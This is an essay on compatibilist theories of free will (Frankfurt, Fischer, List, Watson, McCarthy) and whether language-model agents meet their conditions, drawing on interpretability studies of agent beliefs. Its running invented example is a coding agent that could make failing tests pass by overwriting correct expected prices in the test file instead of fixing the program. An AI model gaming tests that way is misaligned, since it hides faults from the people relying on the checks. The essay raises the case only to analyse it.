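# Free will as guided control, and whether artificial agents can have it

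## What it means to call free will a kind of control

Free will is typically defined as the control over decisions and actions that people need in order to deserve praise or blame for what they do (Levy, *Free Will*, 2024), though philosophers still dispute the definition. In ordinary speech, a free choice is one that was "up to" the person who made it. This can mean that she could have chosen differently, or that she was the source of the choice, as she is the source of picking up a cup of coffee but not of her own heartbeat (*Compatibilism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004). Many theories require that a choice be up to someone in both senses, and some require only one.

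According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), blame usually carries resentment or indignation, which dispose people to rebuke or shun the wrongdoer. Such treatment seems unfair if the act was not up to her, so many philosophers test a theory of free will against judgments about responsibility. If a theory counts a person as free in doing something wrong, but hardly anyone would think it fitting to blame her for it, the theory has probably left something out. Some philosophers, including Susan Wolf, John Martin Fischer and Alfred Mele, go further and define free will as the strongest form of control that moral responsibility requires, whatever that form turns out to be.

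Responsibility here concerns what a person deserves. A parent may scold a toddler for hitting another child, hoping to stop the hitting, without thinking the toddler deserves blame. A morally responsible adult who does wrong deserves blame for the wrong itself, regardless of the good or harm that blaming them does.

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. *Free Will*, a survey of recent research (Waller, 2019), borrows an illustration from the philosopher Eddy Nahmias and his colleagues in which a universe repeatedly restarts from the same conditions and under the same laws. Each time, a woman named Jill decides to steal a necklace at the same moment and steals it. This may seem to leave Jill without free will, a worry that Carl Ginet and Peter van Inwagen developed into the Consequence Argument. According to this argument, no one has any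 power over the distant past or the laws of nature. If determinism is true, the past and the laws together entail every later event, and no one has power over that fact either. Therefore, if determinism is true, no one has power over later events, including Jill's theft. Determinism also seems to threaten the idea that Jill is the source of the theft, since conditions sufficient for it existed before she was born.

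Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Compatibilists need not believe that determinism is true. Levy explains that, on their view, irresistible urges, coercion and brainwashing constrain a person in a way that laws of nature do not. Libertarians (in the non-political sense) reject compatibilism and believe that some people act freely, so they conclude that determinism is false. Free-will sceptics reject the belief that anyone has free will, either because they accept determinism or because they think undetermined events would give people no more control than determined ones.

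### From doing what one wants to guided control

Thomas Hobbes gave the oldest modern form of compatibilism. On his view, a person is free when he finds "no stop" in doing what he has the will or desire to do. Determinism doesn't threaten this kind of freedom, because people in a deterministic world still often do what they want.

However, the account is too broad. A person having a psychotic hallucination may do exactly what she wants, with nothing in her way, but few would call her free. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free will adds that some animals pursue goals and act on their desires but cannot reflect on their alternatives or on the long-term consequences, and that nobody holds them morally responsible.

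Hobbes's successors ran into a related difficulty when they took "could have done otherwise" to mean that the person would have done otherwise if she had wanted to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of Danielle, who has a psychological condition that makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. On her sixteenth birthday her father, who does not know about the condition, offers her a choice between a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to. But she could not want to, so the blond puppy was never a real option for her, even though nothing outside her prevented her from choosing it.

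Cases like these led later compatibilists to ask what lies behind a person's wants. Guided control is an umbrella term for the accounts they developed, which all hold that a decision is free when the agent's own beliefs, values and experience direct it and restrain impulses. Three contrasts from human life illustrate this.

An example of Waller's illustrates the difference between a planned act and a reflex. A woman named Jan shoves into a group of pedestrians on a crowded pavement, and an elderly man falls and is seriously injured. If Jan had an unexpected seizure, anger at her would be out of place, since the movement happened to her. If she was late for a play and ran straight at the group, knowing she might knock someone over, anger would be appropriate. Her body may have moved in much the same way in both cases, but in the second, her goal and her beliefs about the pavement produced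 the movement.

A compulsion is harder to separate from a considered choice, because it too can have a goal. Suppose Jill steals a necklace from a shop after thinking about it, and would have left it there if she had pictured her family's disappointment. Now suppose she has severe kleptomania and no such thought could have stopped her. She may still wait for her moment and hide the necklace with some skill, so she too acts on beliefs and goals. But her judgment can't overrule the urge. In the sense relevant to guided control, an impulse is a tendency to act that operates without the agent's considered judgment or against it.

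The last contrast is between a person's own policy and one that somebody else has implanted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman named Allison, whom someone brainwashes during a nap so that she wakes up wanting to walk her dog. Nothing prevents her from walking the dog, and she does, but the walk is not a free action. Suppose instead that Allison has walked the dog every evening for years because she found that both of them sleep better for it. She wants and does the same thing as the brainwashed Allison, but she came to want it through her own experience. The difference is hard to state exactly, since parents and teachers also put values into people who never asked for them.

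From these contrasts it is possible to draw four conditions, which the various accounts combine in different ways:

1. The agent's beliefs and goals cause the action.
2. The agent's higher-level values govern its lower desires. A man who values his health and also craves a cigarette meets this condition when the value decides what he does.
3. The agent responds to reasons for and against the action, and restrains impulses that would carry it past them.
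4. The values are the agent's own, and it has come to hold them partly through experience. This is the condition of ownership.

The idea that free will is a kind of control is much older than the debate about determinism. Plato divided the soul into reason, spirit and appetite, and thought a person was free when reason guides the other two and a slave when the passions rule.

Among modern authors, Harry Frankfurt asks whether the desire that moves a person is one she wants to be moved by. Gary Watson looks instead to her judgment of what is good. Michael Bratman appeals to the policies by which people govern themselves over time. Susan Wolf emphasizes the ability to act in light of what is true and good, which ties freedom to something outside the agent's own psychology. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require that the process behind an action be the agent's own and that it respond to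 reasons. Christian List argues that an agent can have several options at the level of beliefs and choices even if physics allows only one outcome. Psychologists have reached a similar view by studying self-control. In-Mind's *Free Will in Social Psychology* presents free will as a set of inner capacities for controlling action, and freedom as the ability to resist outside pressure or strong inner impulses.

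An agent, human or artificial, may be free on one of these accounts and unfree on another, so any claim about whether an agent is free has to specify the account. Frankfurt's account, for example, puts no condition on how a person came by her desires. If the brainwashing had been thorough enough to make Allison glad of her new wish, she would pass his test but could still fail Fischer and Ravizza's.

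### Guidance control and the power to do otherwise

Fischer distinguishes two forms of control. Regulative control is the power both to do a thing and to refrain from it. Guidance control is the control an agent shows in what she actually does, whether or not she could have done anything else. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, she has guidance control when her action comes from her own mechanism (their word for the way the action came about) and that mechanism responds to reasons. Guided control, despite the similar name, is the broader family of accounts to which guidance control belongs.

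Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) introduced the case that gave philosophers a reason to separate the two forms of control. Frankfurt argued against the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they could have acted differently. At the time almost nobody questioned this principle, and some philosophers regarded it as an a priori truth.

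In Frankfurt's first example, Jones decides to do something for his own reasons. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and he does it. If the threat made Jones panic so much that he forgot his earlier decision, he is not responsible for the action. But if he acted on that decision, he seems fully responsible, even though the threat would have been enough to make him do it anyway. An opponent can object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty, so Frankfurt changes the example.

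In the new version, a man named Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is clearly going to decide on something else, Black will make sure that he decides, and acts, as Black wishes. He could use a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain. Jones therefore has no alternative to the action. As it happens, Jones decides on that action by himself, for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. Jones could not have done otherwise, but that fact played no part in why he acted. In Fischer's terms, Jones has guidance control but lacks regulative control.

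Frankfurt suggests that Black could predict Jones's decision if Jones's face always twitched before he chose one option and never before he chose the other. In the critics' "flicker of freedom" reply, as *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* presents it, Jones still had a slight alternative because he could have given a different sign. The reply is right about this, but it is hard to see how the power to twitch could be what makes Jones responsible for a murder.

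David Widerker, Carl Ginet and Robert Kane raise a more serious objection. If the sign guarantees Jones's decision, the example assumes determinism at the crucial point, and an incompatibilist (someone who thinks free will is impossible if determinism is true) will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee it, Jones could still decide the other way at the last moment. Frankfurt's defenders have built more elaborate cases to avoid this dilemma, and the dispute is still open.

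Even a successful case supports a conclusion about moral responsibility, which extends to free will only if free will is defined as the control that responsibility requires. The case also doesn't remove every form of the ability to do otherwise, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, whether someone responds to reasons depends partly on what she would do if the reasons were different. But it does make it plausible that the actual history of an action matters more to responsibility than the number of alternatives the agent had. Most accounts of guided control start from this idea, which also allows the same questions to arise for a computer program.

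### A language-model agent and its task

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. In pretraining, engineers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts well how the text continues. In fine-tuning, they adjust the parameters further to change the model's behaviour, either by showing it examples of good answers or by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The parameters then stay fixed in ordinary use.

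A program produces text by picking one piece according to the model's probabilities, usually with some randomness, then adding it to the input and running the model again. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that this randomness is neither choice nor authorship. An advocate of guided control can agree with him on that narrow point, since a die isn't free just because it lands differently each time.

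The other influences on the model's behaviour in a given session are text. The developer's standing instructions come first, followed by the user's request and any accompanying documents. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can affect what follows because it becomes part of the input. It may or may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

A language model alone is not yet an agent. *Against Coercion* (2026) points out that a model can display deep rational analysis in its text and remain entirely passive in execution. A language-model agent is a model together with tools, memory and a loop that lets it take many steps towards a goal. The model writes a tool call, a command in a fixed format, for example to open a file. The surrounding program carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes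 the next step. Memory usually consists of notes that the program saves and supplies again in later sessions, so one task can affect a later one even though the model's parameters have not changed.

Anything that works as a belief or a value in such an agent must therefore lie in the parameters, the session text, the saved notes, or some combination of them.

In an invented example, a delivery company uses a coding agent to maintain the program that calculates its charges. Forty automatic tests compare the program's results with the correct prices, and two of them fail. An employee tells the agent to make the failing tests pass by repairing the program. According to the agent's standing instructions, the tests record prices already agreed with customers. The agent's memory also contains a note from an earlier session, in which somebody altered a test and so hid a fault for weeks. The agent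 can read files, change them and run the tests. To repair the program, it would have to trace a rounding error through several files. It could instead replace two correct prices in the test file with the wrong ones that the program now produces. Either way, all forty tests would pass.

Suppose the agent repairs the program. The correct result does not yet show that anything like a value guided the work. The repair may merely have resembled thousands of others in the training text, or the test file may have been locked. Even if the file was locked, we would need to know how the agent came to make the repair. If it tried to change the tests, failed, and only then repaired the program, the lock explains what happened. If it went straight to the repair because of what the instructions said about customers, the lock played no part, just as Black plays no part in Frankfurt's example because he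 never has to intervene.

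## Whether a machine's beliefs and goals cause what it does

Anyone who says that the coding agent repaired the program because of what its instructions said about customers is making a claim about causes. Christian List's theory of free will rests on claims of this kind. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions, which he takes to be necessary and jointly sufficient, perhaps after some fine-tuning:

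1. Intentional agency: the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: the system sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
3. Causal control: the system's beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of its actions.

A competent adult who signs a contract in ordinary circumstances presumably meets all three, but a sleepwalker or someone acting from compulsion does not.

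Frankfurt's case of Jones and Black gave philosophers a reason to drop the requirement that a free agent have alternatives, but List keeps it. Martin Luther allegedly declared "Here I stand; I can do no other" when he had to reaffirm or renounce his criticism of the Roman Catholic Church. The philosopher Daniel Dennett treats this as the free act of a man who had no alternative. On List's reading, Luther could have renounced his criticism, but only by abandoning values he was not prepared to give up.

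### Explaining a system by its goals

List takes his method from Dennett. Taking the intentional stance towards something means explaining and predicting its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it and assuming that it acts sensibly in light of them. Political scientists do this when they explain a vote by what the voter wanted and which parties she could choose from. Taking the physical stance means working from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of nature. For Dennett, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system.

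List expects many people to find this definition too dependent on the interpreter. He therefore allows a more modest reading, on which the success of such explanations is evidence of agency but isn't what makes something an agent, just as a driving licence is only evidence that its holder can drive.

On either reading, a lower-level explanation does not refute a higher-level one. An engineer can describe the coding agent's computer as electricity flowing through microchips, a series of binary operations, or running software. All three can be correct, and it may also be correct that the agent opened the test file to find out what customers should pay.

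Critics doubt that language models have states stable enough to work as beliefs, since the same model may give inconsistent answers to different users. List replies with Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's argument that an accurate internal map of the world helps with predicting text, so training for prediction could produce states that function as beliefs without anyone intending it. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models whose activity tracks places and dates. Whether such states mean anything to the machine itself is a separate question.

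The model may also not be an agent on its own. Van Lier argues in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* that a chatbot produces meaningful text only together with a person who prompts it and checks the result, so the agent is the pair of them. List answers a similar argument by Sven Nyholm by suggesting that a system may be an agent only while it is choosing, and dormant the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal. This reply fits the coding agent better than a chatbot, because the coding agent takes many steps between the employee's request and the finished repair. But working alone for a long time does not prove agency. Van Lier gives the example of laboratories in which software designs and runs the experiments. These may act autonomously, or their engineers may simply have automated a longer routine than before.

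### Difference-making causes

In List's own example, he raises his arm in a committee meeting because he intends to vote "yes". For the intention to be the difference-making cause of the movement, two counterfactuals (statements about what would happen if things were different) must be true:

1. If he did not have the intention, he would not raise his arm.
2. If he had the intention in other similar circumstances, he would also raise his arm.

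The exact state of his brain fails this test. If one neuron had fired a millisecond later, his brain would not have been in that exact state, but his arm would almost certainly still have gone up. The brain state realises the intention, but it is too specific for the movement to depend on it. To apply List's third condition to a machine, we therefore check whether its actions are sometimes best explained by its goals and representations, or always by its low-level algorithm.

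Suppose the coding agent has the goal of keeping the program's charges equal to the prices agreed with customers. To test the first counterfactual, the company could change the standing instructions to describe the program's new prices as correct and the tests as out of date. It could also ask only for passing tests, without mentioning a repair. An agent that acted on the goal would now edit the tests. If the agent repaired the program anyway, the goal did not make the difference, and a habit from training is the likelier explanation. To test the second, the company would restore the original instructions and vary details that should not matter, such as the file names, the location of the fault and the wording of the request. The agent should then repair the program each time. Because the model's output is partly random, the company would need to run each test many times and compare the rates.

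In these tests, changing the instructions removes the goal only if the goal depends on the instructions. If fine-tuning had put the goal into the model's parameters, the goal would survive the change, and an experimenter would have to alter the model's internals to remove it.

A locked test file would raise a problem for the definition itself. Suppose the file is locked and the agent goes straight to the repair because of its goal. Without the goal, it would have tried to edit the tests, run into the lock and then repaired the program anyway. The goal therefore fails the first counterfactual, even though it produced the repair. Black creates the same difficulty for Jones's reasons. A defender of List can describe the action more narrowly, as repairing the program without first trying to alter the tests, and the goal does make a difference to that. But it seems a weakness that the verdict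 depends on how finely one describes the action, when the agent's reasoning is the same under both descriptions.

### Alternatives in a deterministic system

If a machine's complete state fixes what it does next, it is not obvious how it could have alternatives. One old answer is that an agent can do otherwise if it would succeed if it tried. List (2011), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, rejects this answer because a person who is psychologically incapable of trying lacks the ability, as the case of Danielle and the blond puppy illustrates. He also rejects general dispositions as a substitute, because a pianist may be disposed to play a sonata flawlessly and still be unable to play it in an audition where she freezes. List wants it to be possible, in a plain sense, for the agent to act differently.

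His solution is to distinguish physical possibility from agential possibility, which is possibility at the level of beliefs, goals and choices. In his formal model, a history assigns a state to every moment. Determinism holds if any two possible histories that are identical up to some moment are also identical afterward. An event is possible at a moment if it occurs in a possible history that is identical to the actual one up to that moment. If determinism is true of the physical states, the only such history is the actual one.

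List then groups physical states (micro-states) into larger ones. Many different arrangements of neurons could realise the same larger state, such as wanting chocolate and believing that there is some in the kitchen, but the larger state cannot change unless the micro-state does. List applies the same definition of possibility to histories of larger states, where the result can differ.

Suppose that a simple deterministic machine could be in any of four micro-states when it reads some test results, and that its earlier macro-states were the same in all four cases.

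| Micro-state | Larger state | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| A | Goal: passing tests. Belief: the test file is editable | Repairs the program |
| B | Goal: passing tests. Belief: the test file is editable | Edits the tests |
| C | Goal: passing tests. Belief: the test file is locked | Repairs the program |
| D | Goal: passing tests. Belief: the test file is locked | Repairs the program |

Each micro-state leads to exactly one action, but A and B lead to different actions even though they realise the same larger state. When the machine is in A or B, a complete description of its goal and beliefs therefore doesn't determine its action, so both actions are agentially possible. When it is in C or D, the repair is the only possible action at either level, so grouping micro-states doesn't always create alternatives.

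In a comment on *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, a Brains Blog post in which List explains his view, Jesús Zamora objects that the larger description is merely incomplete. A weather report may not settle whether it will rain tomorrow, he writes, but this does not give the atmosphere several real futures. Two exact copies of a deterministic system will always do the same thing.

List replies in the post that indeterminism at the level of agency concerns only what the larger states leave open, so facts about micro-states cannot refute it. He adds that scientists rightly treat higher-level properties as real when their best explanations need them, and that there may be no privileged lowest level. The last point helps little with a digital computer, which has a well-understood level at which each step determines the next. Zamora and List would agree about everything in the table, but they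 disagree about whether "the machine could have edited the tests" is a claim about its goals and beliefs or about the particular micro-state it was in. Ordinary talk of options supports List, since an economist can say what a shopper could have bought without knowing anything about her neurons. But people who fear determinism are worried about the particular case, and a machine in micro-state A was never going to edit the tests.

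Other critics have examined List's formal model. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) builds a simple probabilistic model from assumptions he thinks List is committed to, and concludes that physical determinism does rule out doing otherwise at the level of agency. In *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, Galeazzi and Rendsvig accept that List's model is formally consistent but argue that it is philosophically inadequate.

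The account also has an awkward consequence for reliable agents. List accepts that free will would be impossible if an agent's psychological states fixed its actions. Suppose an improved version of the coding agent always repairs the program given the same goal and beliefs. On the formal definition, it has no alternative, while a worse version that sometimes cheats does have one. It would be strange if better control by its own goals made an agent less free. List could say that the choice remains open until the agent forms an intention, which then settles what it does. But if the goals and beliefs always lead to the same intention, they still fix the action.

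The computer scientist John McCarthy (2000) offered a way around this. He pictures the world as a set of connected deterministic devices. To find out what one device can do, he disconnects its outputs and considers every sequence of signals that someone could send in its place. In his example, a counter starts at 0, adds the numbers it receives and never goes down. Another device is about to send it a 2, so the counter will never be at 1. That device could set the counter to 1, because sending a 1 instead of the 2 would do so, but it won't. To apply this method to the coding agent, we would disconnect the model from its tools and consider what commands sent in its place could achieve. If the test file is open, the agent can edit it, even if it reliably chooses not to.

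It is hard to decide where to make the cut. McCarthy notes that if we disconnect a person at the joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of movements would take him over it. If we cut further in, the limits of his muscles count again. A cut between Danielle's aversion and her hand would imply that she can pick up the blond puppy, which is the mistake that the example was meant to expose. McCarthy thinks that several notions of "can" are useful and that none is best.

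Both accounts distinguish having alternatives from behaving randomly. A program that samples words at random might write either "fixed" or "repaired" in its final message and still have only one action open to it. If the program always picked the most probable word, a blank line in a file might still switch the agent from one action to the other while its goal and beliefs stayed the same. List says that an agent has alternatives at the level of agency when several options are available to it, and that free will also requires intentional agency and causal control. If a random number alone determined whether the agent edited the tests, the agent's goal would not be the difference-making cause of what it did.

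### Chess computers, thermostats and the observer

A chess computer scores the legal moves in a position and plays the one with the highest score. It seems to choose between alternatives in light of a goal. A thermostat also looks like a simple agent, since it turns the heating on when it registers a temperature below its target. Few people would say that either has free will.

List replies that we should ascribe free will to a system only if viewing it as a choosing agent explains it better than not doing so. A rule that assigns a next position to each position on the board explains the chess computer equally well without mentioning choice, and a mechanical description is enough for the thermostat. He concedes in a footnote that the rule for the chess computer may involve choice after all if we can state it only by referring to the goal of maximising a score. But we often need to refer to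 choice to explain human beings, and he says the same could hold for an AI system so complex that other explanations are "practically infeasible".

Whether an explanation is feasible depends on who is explaining. McCarthy imagines Martians with superhuman computing power who can work out a chess program's move from its initial electronic state. Someone with less computing power could run the same program on another computer. An ordinary chess player may only be able to rule out the disastrous moves, without knowing which of two others the program will make. If an agent has free will because its behavior can't feasibly be explained without treating it as an agent, the coding agent might have free will for the delivery company but not for the Martians. It could also lose its free will if engineers developed better tools for studying it.

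List has softened the test. In the first version of his paper, from 2024, he asked whether it is "explanatorily indispensable" to view the system as a choosing agent. In the latest version (List 2025), he asks whether there are "good explanatory reasons" to do so. The Martians could always dispense with talk of goals, but they might still have good reasons to use it. Their calculation from the electronics would predict the repair, but it would not by itself show that the agent would have made the repair if the files had different names, or that it would have edited the tests if the agreed prices had changed. Whether the goal passes these two counterfactual tests is a fact about the agent, and the Martians and the delivery company would get the same answer if they checked.

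However, the thermostat passes them too. With its target at 20 degrees, the heating comes on in a room at 18 and in any similar room that is cold enough. If the target is lowered to 15, the heating stays off in the room at 18. Difference-making is independent of the observer but too easy to satisfy. The requirement that excludes the thermostat again depends on the observer's limits. A defender of List could instead ask how much a goal explains. The thermostat's target controls one switch in response to one measurement. The coding agent's goal, if it has one, would lead to different actions in different programs, including ones that nobody foresaw. This seems the better defence, but it makes free will a matter of degree. McCarthy accepts this. On his view, a car has no free will, a chess program has "a minimal kind" and a human being has a lot.

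McCarthy also distinguishes having choices from knowing about them. A chess program scores its moves one at a time, whereas a human player can consider all her moves together and notice that her position is cramped, with few moves that avoid disaster. He thinks useful robots will need this kind of knowledge, for example to see that they have too few options now and should arrange to have more next time.

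### Martela's two agents

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University, argued in 2025 that some language-model agents already meet List's three conditions. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he examined Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft.

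Voyager's designers connected the language model GPT-4 to the game. One part of the system proposes new tasks suited to exploration. GPT-4 writes code to carry them out, then uses errors and feedback from the game to improve it. Voyager stores useful pieces of code in a library and combines them later. From the intentional stance, Voyager has aims, chooses between ways of pursuing them and acts on the choice. Martela concludes that to understand and predict such agents, we need to assume they have free will. He adds that free will is not sufficient for moral responsibility.

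His argument analyses descriptions of two systems, Voyager and a fictional drone. It gives a reason to accept the first two conditions for Voyager, since an explanation that ignored Voyager's tasks and options would leave out most of what it does. To show causal control, someone would also have to remove or alter a goal and record whether the action changed, which nobody can do with a fictional drone. Voyager's designers could only send queries to GPT-4, so they could have changed the tasks it received but not the states inside the model. A task the program supplies is also a weaker candidate for the agent's own goal than a state that persists within the model.

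### Editing beliefs inside a model

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) intervened directly inside gpt-oss-20b, a model whose parameters are public. The model acted as an agent in a small text-based world, a nine-by-nine grid where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid, wrote out some reasoning and moved left, right, up or down. Because the researchers knew the best moves in every position, they could ask whether a bad move came from a false belief, a preference for the wrong outcome or a failure to act on either.

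They estimated the agent's beliefs with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact, such as whether the agent has the key, from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They estimated the agent's values by finding the values that would best explain its moves. From these estimates they calculated the belief-action gap, the expected value the agent loses by making its actual move instead of the best move given its estimated beliefs. If the best move were worth 2 by the agent's values and its actual move were worth 1.5, the gap would be 0.5.

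The agent's moves agreed better with its estimated beliefs and values after it had reasoned. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced it to move without reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. However, its beliefs became harder to read. The probes identified its exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. The researchers also report three failures in which the model's output correctly described a direction as blocked by a wall, but the agent moved that way anyway.

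The estimated values predicted the agent's moves only weakly. After reasoning, they predicted 45.2% of held-out moves, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Before reasoning, they predicted only 29.2%. A gap calculated from these estimates may therefore partly reflect errors in them rather than a failure of the agent to act on its values.

Agreement between beliefs and moves is only a correlation, so the interventions matter more for List's third condition. When Okcu and colleagues transplanted part of the reasoning from one decision into another, the agent's move followed the transplanted text. Editing activations during the reasoning gave them only limited control over the move. The probes may have read information that the model does not use, or the edits may have missed the right place or changed too little. Either way, the edits give no good evidence that the belief-like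 states the probes found were difference-making causes of the moves.

The written reasoning is more plausibly a cause of the agent's choice, but the decision did not always appear there first. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the agent choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In 753 decisions where the text also announced a choice, the preference almost always settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). The transplants nevertheless indicate that the text before the announcement affected the choice.

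None of this yet amounts to control by a goal. A state that worked as the goal of getting the key would combine with beliefs about the grid, so that the agent went left in one layout, up in another and around a wall in a third. Transplanted reasoning may simply favour "left". An experimenter could also find an internal feature that made the agent go left, label it and use it to steer, but that feature would send the agent left even when the key was on the right. Okcu and colleagues used one fixed layout for their main analyses, which makes it hard to tell a goal from a habit of moving in certain directions at certain places.

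*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes part of what a better test would need. The researchers change a grid's layout without changing its difficulty, give the agent tasks with several goals, and use probes to look for beliefs and multi-step plans. They note that an agent may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and that an agent with the wrong goal may behave well when doing so serves that goal. A direct test of causal control would combine these varied tasks with edits to the goal itself. The present evidence makes it plausible that text in the coding agent's session, including an instruction about agreed prices, can affect what it does, but does not establish that an enduring goal in its parameters does so.

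### Whether the three conditions are enough

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts List's conditions as necessary but denies that they are sufficient. It distinguishes functional autonomy, strong free will and moral responsibility. A system with functional autonomy pursues fixed ends flexibly and without moment-to-moment human intervention. Strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. The paper argues that self-driving cars and current language models have at most functional autonomy. It also argues that List, by calling this free will, makes it easier for developers to say that "the system decided, not us".

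This last worry counts for less against List than the critique suggests, since he denies that free will is enough for responsibility. The critique also accuses him of treating higher-level states as convenient summaries that cause nothing, but his third condition requires such states to be causes. Its argument about the origin of goals is stronger. Following the philosopher Robert Kane, the critique holds that free agents must be the ultimate source of their own ends, and that a goal a developer has coded does not become the system's own just because the system pursues it in complex ways. List replies that even human beings cannot control everything that shaped their character. That is a fair reply to Kane's strongest demand, but it leaves open whether a weaker condition on the origin of a goal should apply.

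The critique also claims that revising one's goals requires conscious experience and emotions such as guilt, pride and regret, because caring about values involves feeling. It cites experiments by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues in which people's willingness to ascribe free will depended on whether they ascribed such emotions. Those experiments concern when people call something free, and don't establish what revising a goal requires. One can hold that free will requires the ability to revise goals without accepting that this ability requires feeling. The coding agent would satisfy List's conditions if the goal of keeping charges equal to agreed prices controlled everything it did, even if it couldn't assess whether that goal was worth pursuing.

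## Higher-order desires, values and plans

Many philosophers think self-government requires more than List's three conditions. On accounts that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) calls "coherentist", an agent governs her action if and only if her motive is in harmony with a mental state that represents her point of view on the action. The entry attributes such accounts to Harry Frankfurt, Gary Watson and Michael Bratman, among others, and these three disagree about which mental state represents the agent's point of view.

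### Frankfurt's three addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) defines a first-order desire as a desire to do or not do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a certain desire. He uses "will" in a special sense, to mean the desire that actually moves a person to act.

A second-order volition is a desire that a particular desire be one's will. Someone has one if, for example, she wants to be moved by her desire to concentrate on her work rather than by her desire to chat. Not all second-order desires are volitions. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them better if he knew what it is like to crave the drug. The doctor wants to have the craving, but he does not want it to make him take the drug.

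Frankfurt then compares three addicts who have the same physiological addiction and inevitably take the drug. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to determine what he does. Because he takes the drug anyway, he does not have the will he wants, and it makes sense for him to say that the force moving him to take it is not his own.

The wanton addict may have the same two conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which of them he acts on. "Wanton" is Frankfurt's term for any agent that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions. Frankfurt thinks all non-human animals with desires are wantons, as are very young children. A wanton addict can be highly intelligent and may think hard about how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants his craving to determine what he does.

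The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. If his craving began to fade, he would do what he could to renew it. Frankfurt holds that this man's will is not free, because the craving would win whether or not he wanted it to. But he takes the drug freely, since he acts on the desire he wants to act on, and he may be morally responsible for taking it. He resembles Jones, who could not have decided otherwise but decided for his own reasons.

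Frankfurt's definitions could apply to machines. He allows that someone can want something without feeling any sensation or emotion at the prospect of it, and even without being aware of wanting it. He also thinks members of some novel species could be persons, since what matters is the structure of the will. Having the right structure doesn't require a struggle. Some people want to be kind and act kindly without effort or forethought, and Frankfurt says that freedom comes easily to them. An agent that repairs a program without any sign of temptation could therefore be free on his account, if it has second-order volitions.

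### Watson on wanting and valuing

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) locates the difference in where a desire comes from. One of his examples is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The player sees no value in the injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. In other cases, a person values what she desires, but desires it more strongly than its value to her justifies.

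Watson explains the distinction using decision theory. Suppose a programmer gives a properly repaired program a value of 10 and a falsified test file a value of 3. An attempted repair has an 80% chance of success and is worth nothing if it fails, so its expected value is 8. Falsifying the file is certain to work, so its expected value is 3, and she should attempt the repair. On the view Watson associates with David Hume, reason only calculates expected values, and the 10 and the 3 come from her desires. On the view he takes from Plato, reason also sets the 10 and the 3, because judging something good includes being motivated to pursue it. Appetites and passions motivate her independently of reason, and may move her towards falsifying the test file whatever values reason has assigned.

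An agent's valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, produces her judgments about what to do, all things considered. Her motivational system is the set of considerations that actually move her. Watson says that people act freely to the extent that the first determines the second. A kleptomaniac's desire to steal operates independently of her judgment about stealing. Watson thinks we regard her thefts as unfree because of this independence, which has nothing to do with determinism.

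Watson admits that it is hard to say what valuing is. He suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends that she would put forward, in a calm and honest moment, as defining a good and defensible life. Some attitudes sound like values but fail this test. For example, a person's upbringing may leave her with an aversion to divorce, so that she feels guilty at the thought and calls divorce wicked, even though she sees no justification for staying in her own marriage. In his view, this aversion does not mean that she values staying married.

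### Why a second-order desire should speak for the agent

Watson's main objection to Frankfurt is that second-order volitions are only desires. Adding them to a conflict, he writes, "is just to increase the number of contenders". Suppose the unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to win, but also wants to be a carefree person who gives in to cravings. His second-order desires now conflict. A third-order desire could favour one side, but the same objection would apply to it, and so on without end. If he didn't care which of his second-order desires won, he would be a wanton about those desires.

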